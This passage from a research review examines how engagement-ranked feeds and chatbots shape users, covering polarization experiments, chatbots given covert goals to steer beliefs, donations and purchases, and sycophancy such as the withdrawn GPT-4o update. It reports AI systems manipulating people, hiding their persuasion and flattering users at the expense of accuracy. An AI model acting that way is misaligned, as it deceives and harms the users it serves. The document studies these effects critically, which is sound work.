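Suppose $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$. Without system 1, the user views five items on average and gains one point from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

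| Moreishness ($p$) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the user four points worse off, so they stop visiting. A platform that tracks only engagement sees engagement double and then collapse without warning.

The platform could also have reached eight items by making content that stays interesting for longer, with $q=0.875$ and no moreishness. The user's welfare would then be 8 instead of 2. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell which kind of improvement it has made.

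Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for the user. If $v$ rises with moreishness as $v=2+p$, welfare climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at $p=0.55$, where the user views about six items. It then falls to zero at about $p=0.9$, where they view between 14 and 15. A platform that maximises engagement raises $p$ to that point.

Welfare never drops below zero in this model because users know what a visit is worth on average and stay away if it isn't worthwhile. People who underestimate how long they will stay could do worse. The model also keeps the user's preferences fixed, so it describes a feed that serves people badly without changing what they want. How often real feeds do this has to be measured.

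### Asking people what they wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

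Tweets in the engagement-based set were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to a political out-group (0.24) than those in the chronological set. Readers also felt angrier after reading them (0.27) and worse about the other political side (0.17).

Participants valued the political tweets in the engagement-based set less than those in the chronological set, by 0.18 standard deviations, but they rated the engagement-based tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06. The claim that feeds show people what they don't want therefore held for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole. The overall gain in satisfaction was small, however, even though the ranking method increased time spent on the platform in Twitter's internal tests.

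Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based timeline, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore leave them with a more one-sided feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without any increase in content from the reader's own side. A real platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, so it might also find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

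The survey asked which tweets people wanted but not how many, so it could not detect the kind of overconsumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Someone might approve of every tweet and still wish they had stopped reading an hour earlier.

A more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. The study used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and compared these with the values users said they held. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm amplified when it chose among those posts correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans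 (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

The likely cause is replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and those Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If someone argues with a post they dislike, the system may therefore show them more posts like it, which they also argue with. Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test, and their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

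### Experiments that changed the feed

Most experiments on whether feeds change people concern politics. Many of them measure affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other party and its supporters. Researchers often do this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The best-known early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to move consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for up to three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related experiments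 that removed reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed political adverts also found no effect on polarization. Many people concluded that the algorithm did not cause polarization, although effects smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations could have gone undetected.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues left X's algorithm on and changed the position of one kind of post. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which flagged posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. These made up about a tenth of the average feed. After leaving the feed unchanged for three days, the extension moved such posts far down the feed for one group and added more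 of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence intervals are wide (0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first figure), but the two results support each other because reducing and increasing hostile posts had opposite effects. Three-quarters of participants had noticed no impact on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment, so they don't know how long the change in warmth lasted.

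In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

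Switching on X's algorithmic feed made people use X more and moved their opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the policy and news questions. For example, 25% of those who switched it on called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions, even though this comparison had three times as many people. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarization.

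The longest of these experiments tested feeds that were meant to reduce polarization. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They compared the platforms' normal ranking with five alternatives. One ranked posts higher if they showed compassion or reasoning and lower if they showed outrage, and another added items from reputable news outlets. On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees.

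This is weak evidence on its own. The study had ten planned main outcomes, so one could easily have passed the usual threshold for significance by chance, and the final survey received only 3,739 responses. But the results for all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the effect is close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

People with the altered feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest for the feed with added news, which was also one of the two that clearly reduced polarization. A feed that is better for society may therefore suit its users less. The altered feeds reduced time spent on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day but increased it on X by about 19 seconds, so X's ranking, at least, did not maximize the time people spent there.

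| Experiment | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Up to 3 months | Algorithm off (Facebook, Instagram) | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1 week | Hostile posts moved down (X) | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1 week | Hostile posts added (X) | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
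| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Algorithm on (X) | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Algorithm off (X) | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Stray and colleagues | 6 months | Five "prosocial" rankings (Facebook, Reddit, X) | Gap in warmth between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation for the null results is that the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. When Gauthier and colleagues switched it on, people began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts could still appear in a chronological feed. After the experiment, posts by conservative accounts would have been 60% more common in these people's chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off after years of use leaves in place the list of followed accounts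 that it helped to build. This would explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect when they, too, switched the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were easier to influence. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Switching the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people would be a better test.

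The same mechanism affects Milli and colleagues' audit, which used the chronological feed to represent users' own choices, although the ranking had already influenced whom those users followed. The comparison may therefore understate how far the feed as a whole had moved from what people would have chosen without the ranking.

The experiments also measured different things. Opinions about a current event, such as a criminal investigation, may change within weeks, while party loyalty and dislike of the other party usually take longer. This fits the results for X's own algorithm, which changed opinions but had no detectable effect on polarization. Piccardi and colleagues did change people's feelings about the other party by removing about 90% of the most hostile posts, but this was a much more targeted change than switching to chronological order. Reactions to single posts are a poor guide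 to lasting attitudes. In the study by Milli and colleagues, participants felt worse about the other side right after reading tweets picked by the algorithm, yet seven weeks of the algorithm a few months later had no detectable effect on affective polarization.

Length of exposure explains little of the difference. One week produced a shift of about two degrees and six months produced 1.5, while up to three months on a chronological feed produced no detectable shift. The comparison is rough, because Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people who saw a fair amount of political content and told them to use X daily in a browser. Stray and colleagues could not change the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use takes place, so their participants probably had less exposure to the altered feeds.

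All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else's stayed the same, so they don't measure how ranking affects what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. Suppose that years of engagement ranking have raised the share of angry posts on a platform from 5% to 15%, and that the algorithm raises it further to 20% in each user's feed. Moving one user to a chronological feed reduces the share in that user's feed from 20% to 15%. The experiment measures the effect of this five-point drop but misses the effect of the earlier ten-point rise, because that rise affects the feeds of both the treated group and the control group.

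Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, because journalists and politicians would then have a reason to post more constructively. This is plausible, but no experiment of this kind has tested it.

### Did the feeds learn to change people?

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which people's choices train a recommender and the recommender then shapes their preferences. The field experiments cover the second part of this loop, the feed's effect on people. Random assignment separates changes that a feed caused from changes that would have happened anyway. None of the experiments tests whether a system learned to change people because doing so increased its reward, as Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulated recommender did.

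To show that a recommender system had learned to change users' opinions, researchers would have to establish that the changed users produced more of what the system was trained to increase, and that this had affected its training. Gauthier and colleagues found that engagement on X rose when they switched the algorithm on, but it may have risen because the posts were more entertaining. Their experiment can't show whether people used X more because their opinions had shifted.

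Public information about the algorithm gives some reason to doubt that it planned the shift. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. These predictions don't cover how a user's opinions will affect their clicks next month. The conservative tilt could be a by-product of promoting posts that get reactions, or it could reflect the preferences of the platform's owner, Elon Musk. His preferences can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier study found that the algorithm favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, before Musk bought the company.

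Platforms use A/B tests to choose between versions of their ranking, often based on how many users come back. Krueger and colleagues' simulations showed that this kind of selection can favour systems that change their users, even if each system looks only one step ahead. An outside researcher with a browser extension can't rule this out, because the extension changes what a person sees but doesn't reveal how the company trained its ranking or why it kept one version over another.

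## How much can a chatbot with a hidden aim change beliefs and actions?

Researchers who study chatbots, unlike outsiders who study a company's feed, can set the machine's goal themselves. They give the chatbot an instruction that the user never sees, such as to promote a particular product, and compare its users with people who got neutral advice or none. These experiments show what a chatbot can do with a covert goal, but they don't measure how often ordinary chatbots flatter or steer people without such an instruction.

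The experiments measure propensity, which is how often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much it changes people's beliefs or actions. A chatbot can score high on one and low on the other. For example, it might nag people who ignore it, or change people's minds with a list of facts.

### Policies, funds and supplements

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much their company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, changed people's beliefs and actions. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

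Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated their support for a policy, split an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, or said which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned them at random to three groups:

- Under explicit steering, people chatted with a model that had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues to reach it.
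- Under non-explicit steering, the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use such cues. The researchers also told it not to deceive people or make things up.
- The control group had no chatbot. They turned over flip cards with short arguments, which also favoured one side.

Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and received two offers. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a non-profit. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra dollar on the plan they had just made. In health, they could ask to see an adviser and give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement. None of the funds, supplements or non-profits existed, and participants couldn't look them up because they had to stay in the browser window.

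A belief counted as flipped if someone began on the side opposite the promoted one and crossed the midpoint of the scale. It counted as strengthened if someone began at the midpoint or on the promoted side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the promoted end.

The table uses odds ratios to compare each kind of steering with the cards. In finance, for example, 153 people who saw the cards switched to the fund the cards favoured and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. Under explicit steering, 327 switched and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 3.44. The share who switched was 35% with the cards and 65% under explicit steering. Each cell lists explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second, with brackets around ratios whose 95% confidence interval includes 1 (no difference).

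| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | (1.04) / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / (0.79) |
| Signed petition or asked for adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | (1.20) / (1.16) | (1.07) / (1.05) |
| Gave up or staked money | (1.25) / (1.25) | 1.52 / 1.38 | (1.16) / (1.02) |

In health, the model without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards. It strengthened the beliefs of 50% of the people whose beliefs could have become stronger, compared with 58% for the cards. Participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

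The choice of control also affects the comparison between health and finance. The explicitly steered model strengthened a larger share of beliefs in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but its odds ratio was far higher in finance because the cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs there. The cards were themselves one-sided, so the ratios measure how much a chatbot adds to a few one-sided arguments. Isolating the effect of the hidden goal would require a control group that chatted with a neutral model.

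The effects on money were smaller. The share of participants who donated rose from 12% to 15%, which could be chance, and the share who paid for a supplement trial stayed at about 10 or 11%. In finance, 62% staked the extra dollar under explicit steering, compared with 52% after the cards. But participants who took that bet could win a dollar and lose only fifty cents, so taking it is little evidence of harm.

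Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. For example, participants in India were more willing to commit to an action on health or policy, although fewer of them strengthened their views. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not carry over to another. This caution is sensible, but the comparisons pool all three experimental groups, including people who saw only cards. The differences may therefore reflect how people in each country answer surveys or value a bonus, and they don't show that the chatbot had a different effect in India.

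### Manipulative cues and persuasive success

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering", which means blaming or belittling an out-group. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where nobody had asked for manipulation.

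Explicit steering produced more than three times as many cues as non-explicit steering, but this made little difference to the outcome. On policy, explicit steering flipped 49% of opposing beliefs and non-explicit steering flipped 46%, a gap that could easily be chance. The petition and donation rates were also nearly equal. In finance, explicit steering did significantly better only at strengthening beliefs. In health, it did better on both belief measures, but the researchers didn't count cues there and only one of the two models was told not to deceive, so it is unclear whether the cues explain the result.

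People were less likely to move towards the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it used othering or tried to make them doubt their sources of information. This doesn't prove that appeals to guilt backfire, since a model might use them only when it is already failing to persuade someone.

The cues are also hard to count. The language model that counted them was 95% accurate on clear examples but 57% on a set full of borderline ones. On a small sample of that set, experts' agreement with the model scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and experts' agreement with lay raters was slightly below chance. Errors of this size could hide a real link between cues and success. Still, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,035 conversations in which a chatbot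 with a hidden incentive gave everyday advice. The manipulative strategies in a conversation did not correlate with how far the person's belief shifted.

### Hidden preferences in advice and shopping

An earlier and smaller experiment gave the chatbot goals that were plainly bad for the user. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine a problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, and to rate four solutions before and after a chat with GPT-4o. One solution was good and the other three were harmful, like a tracker with a low price but an expensive subscription. Under its instructions, the manipulative chatbot would earn 100 points for getting the person to prefer one particular harmful solution, 50 for either of the other two harmful ones and none for the good one.

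In the money scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 28% with a neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. A third chatbot, which was manipulative and also had a catalogue of psychological tactics, was no more effective than the first. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. That goes a little too far, because the first chatbot also had each person's personality scores and instructions to consider their vulnerabilities. The experiment shows that a catalogue of tactics adds little when a model is already looking for vulnerabilities.

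*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the goal. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software secretly marked a random one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so about 20% of readers would have picked a sponsored book by chance. The last column shows how accurately readers identified the sponsored books afterwards. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

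| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

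The conditions in the second and third rows used the same interface and differed only in the chatbot's instructions. This difference raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points. When the chatbot hid its persuasion, that gain shrank by about 60%, but the persuasion was much harder to notice. The chatbot worked largely by giving unsponsored books less attention. It wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and it attached more caveats to the unsponsored books. The conversations in which it did this most were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice.

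Readers could then swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no detectable difference between groups, so people valued the books they had been talked into about as much as others valued theirs. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five points in the persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues call this drop modest, though it is a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. Readers probably lost little by choosing a sponsored book, because the sponsored books were picked at random and were no worse than the rest. A real sponsor may have more reason to promote a bad product.

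### What makes political conversation persuasive

The largest experiments concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The conversations moved opinions by an average, across conditions, of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. For two of the models, conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

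Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added less than half a point. Presenting facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

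The researchers also trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, and made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as GPT-4o. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The score did not reward accuracy, so the result resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed, where anything left out of the objective declined.

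Accuracy fell further in other comparisons. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and strategy, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. They suspect that the errors are a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so it was a weak test of whether falsehoods persuade.

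The number of claims also seems to explain why AI now persuades people better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Although the debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

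The AI typically replied with 294 words in less than a second, while a human debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

### Signatures, donations and time

People can report a new opinion without acting on it, so the more useful experiments ask them to do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions, which required entering their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

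Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition but the worst of eight for getting people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for the best strategy, a mixture of all the others. Across strategies and models, the effects on opinions and on signing did not correlate, though this estimate is imprecise because one study had only 8 conditions and the other 15. The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already did, so the chatbot seems to have persuaded the first group and mobilised the second.

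AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while a chat with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

Most of this influence fades. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In a follow-up survey five to ten months after the contest, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This fading may not matter to a persuader who needs only one signature, purchase or vote, because the action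 still counts after the opinion has faded.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of manipulative wording on 120 people lasted at least a week, but the evidence is too weak to rely on. Participants read prepared responses instead of talking to a chatbot that adapted to them. The measure of persistence comes from a model of how influence spreads, which scores even the neutral wording at 0.32, compared with 0.61 for the most persistent kind of manipulation. The paper also gives two different values, 0.71 and 0.90, for what appears to be the same correlation between the strength of the manipulation and its effect.

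### How the experimental setting changes the estimates

Paying participants increases the attention they give a chatbot. Conversations in the contest with experts lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a political chatbot that long unprompted. Payment doesn't fully explain their attention, because participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges for the same fee and stayed for an average of seven, although they had signed up for a study. People who already consult a chatbot about their health or money give it attention without being paid, so effects measured in paid studies should be reduced less when estimating its influence.

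Using invented products probably inflates the effect on beliefs because, as in the two-button task, participants start with no favourite and have no other source of information. The effect on spending is harder to predict. People may have little interest in an unknown supplement however well a chatbot argues for it, or they may spend a bonus easily because it never felt like theirs. Low stakes also give them little reason to check the advice.

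Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this could not easily explain an effect still visible months later. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but it gives little reason to rule out this explanation for the other 11 points.

Ethical rules probably lower the estimates. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm would be indefensible, and Sabour and colleagues screened out people with physical or mental health conditions, who may be among the easiest to exploit. An average over healthy volunteers would not reveal the pattern in Williams and colleagues' simulations, where the chatbot learned to target the most susceptible 2% of users. The chatbots in most of these experiments also had only one conversation to win someone's trust.

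Debriefing limits what researchers can learn about how long a chatbot's influence lasts. Akbulut and colleagues ended each session with a video, an explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood the deception. This protects people, but a real manipulator would never correct the deception, so any later survey would measure only the influence that remained after the debriefing.

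### True facts and a hidden aim

Non-explicit steering is the hardest case to classify. The model was told not to deceive, and more than 90% of its replies about policy contained none of the eight cues, yet it changed about as many minds as the model told to manipulate. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* counts covert steering towards a hidden objective as manipulation, whatever the tactics. El-Sayed and colleagues class an appeal to relevant facts and sound reasons as rational persuasion, so under their definition a hidden aim alone doesn't make it manipulation.

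A chatbot with a hidden aim can mislead people even when everything it says is true. Suppose there are ten good reasons to buy a fund and ten not to, and a chatbot that earns a commission mentions only the first ten. Users who think the chatbot is impartial will conclude that the fund has few drawbacks. If they knew about the commission, they could ask what the chatbot had left out, just as the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could allow for the prosecutor's motives because she knew them.

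People may not make that allowance even when they can. In the bookshop experiment, readers who got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels still chose sponsored books 55.5% of the time, so more than four-fifths of the chatbot's effect remained. The labels identified the sponsored books, but readers couldn't tell from them that the chatbot had described the rival books grudgingly. Warnings that explain each tactic during the conversation seem to work much better, at least in the DISARM experiment. The slanted descriptions in the bookshop experiment therefore mattered more than the secrecy of the goal. They would count as manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition if they misrepresented the alternatives.

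Nobody knows why making more claims makes political persuasion more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with good reasoning, but the third is a mental shortcut that a chatbot producing 37 claims in a quarter of an hour could easily exploit. Slowing the AI down reduced its effect, but that result fits all three explanations. A better test would keep the strongest arguments fixed and add weak ones.

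The facts also have to be true, and people in these conversations could rarely tell whether they were. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

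## Do ordinary chatbots steer their users?

The chatbots in those experiments promoted a fund or a book because researchers had told them to. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, but its developer may train it on users' approval, and its owner may earn more if people keep talking to it. Either can lead a chatbot to influence people in ways that nobody planned. The best-studied example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or works against the user's interests.

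Sycophancy is harder to judge than secret sponsorship because users often like it. A thumbs up for a flattering answer may mean that the chatbot exploited a flaw in how its developer measures success, or that it gave the user what they wanted.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

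OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

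A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do this together. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If user ratings are added at 20% of the total, the honest reply still scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If a second change of the same size raises their share to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

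The tests before release did not detect the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts who tested the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good, and later said this was the wrong call.

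Early use had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In its first, simpler explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would in future give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

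Diverging goals explain much of this episode. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, so part of the training rewarded something the company said it didn't want, much as in Williams and colleagues' simulations. But the people in the A/B test apparently preferred the new version. They may have enjoyed each agreeable reply and then tired of the personality, or the later complaints may have come from different people. Neither account includes data that would settle this or show how often the model encouraged anger or rash decisions.

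### Being told you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how agreeable replies affect people. They first checked how often 11 models sided with users. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The human figure is 0% because the researchers picked only posts with that verdict. When their replies took a clear position, the models also endorsed 47% of potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

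According to the study's 2025 preprint, these tests ran between March and August 2025 and included models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Developers have since released several newer generations, so the rates may be higher or lower for the chatbots people use now.

In the main experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. One version had instructions to treat the person's actions as justified, and the other as unjustified. People who got the agreeable version were surer that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or put things right, by half a point. They rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

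Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects on judgement were larger in this group. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. People trusted the supposed human more, but the reply had the same effect on their judgement either way.

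The experiments compare a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that takes the other side, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead them to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. These measures differ from apologising or feeling in the right, but the result suggests that the critical chatbot accounts for part of the gap. The sycophantic and neutral chatbots might also have similar effects because, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, people often take a neutral reply as agreement.

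Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the critical one. Someone describing a row may want sympathy, which an agreeable chatbot supplies, but many participants seem to have thought they were getting an outside opinion when the chatbot was only agreeing with them. This is better evidence that the chatbot's goals differed from its users' than the effect on apologies is, since some people who decide not to apologise are right.

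### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

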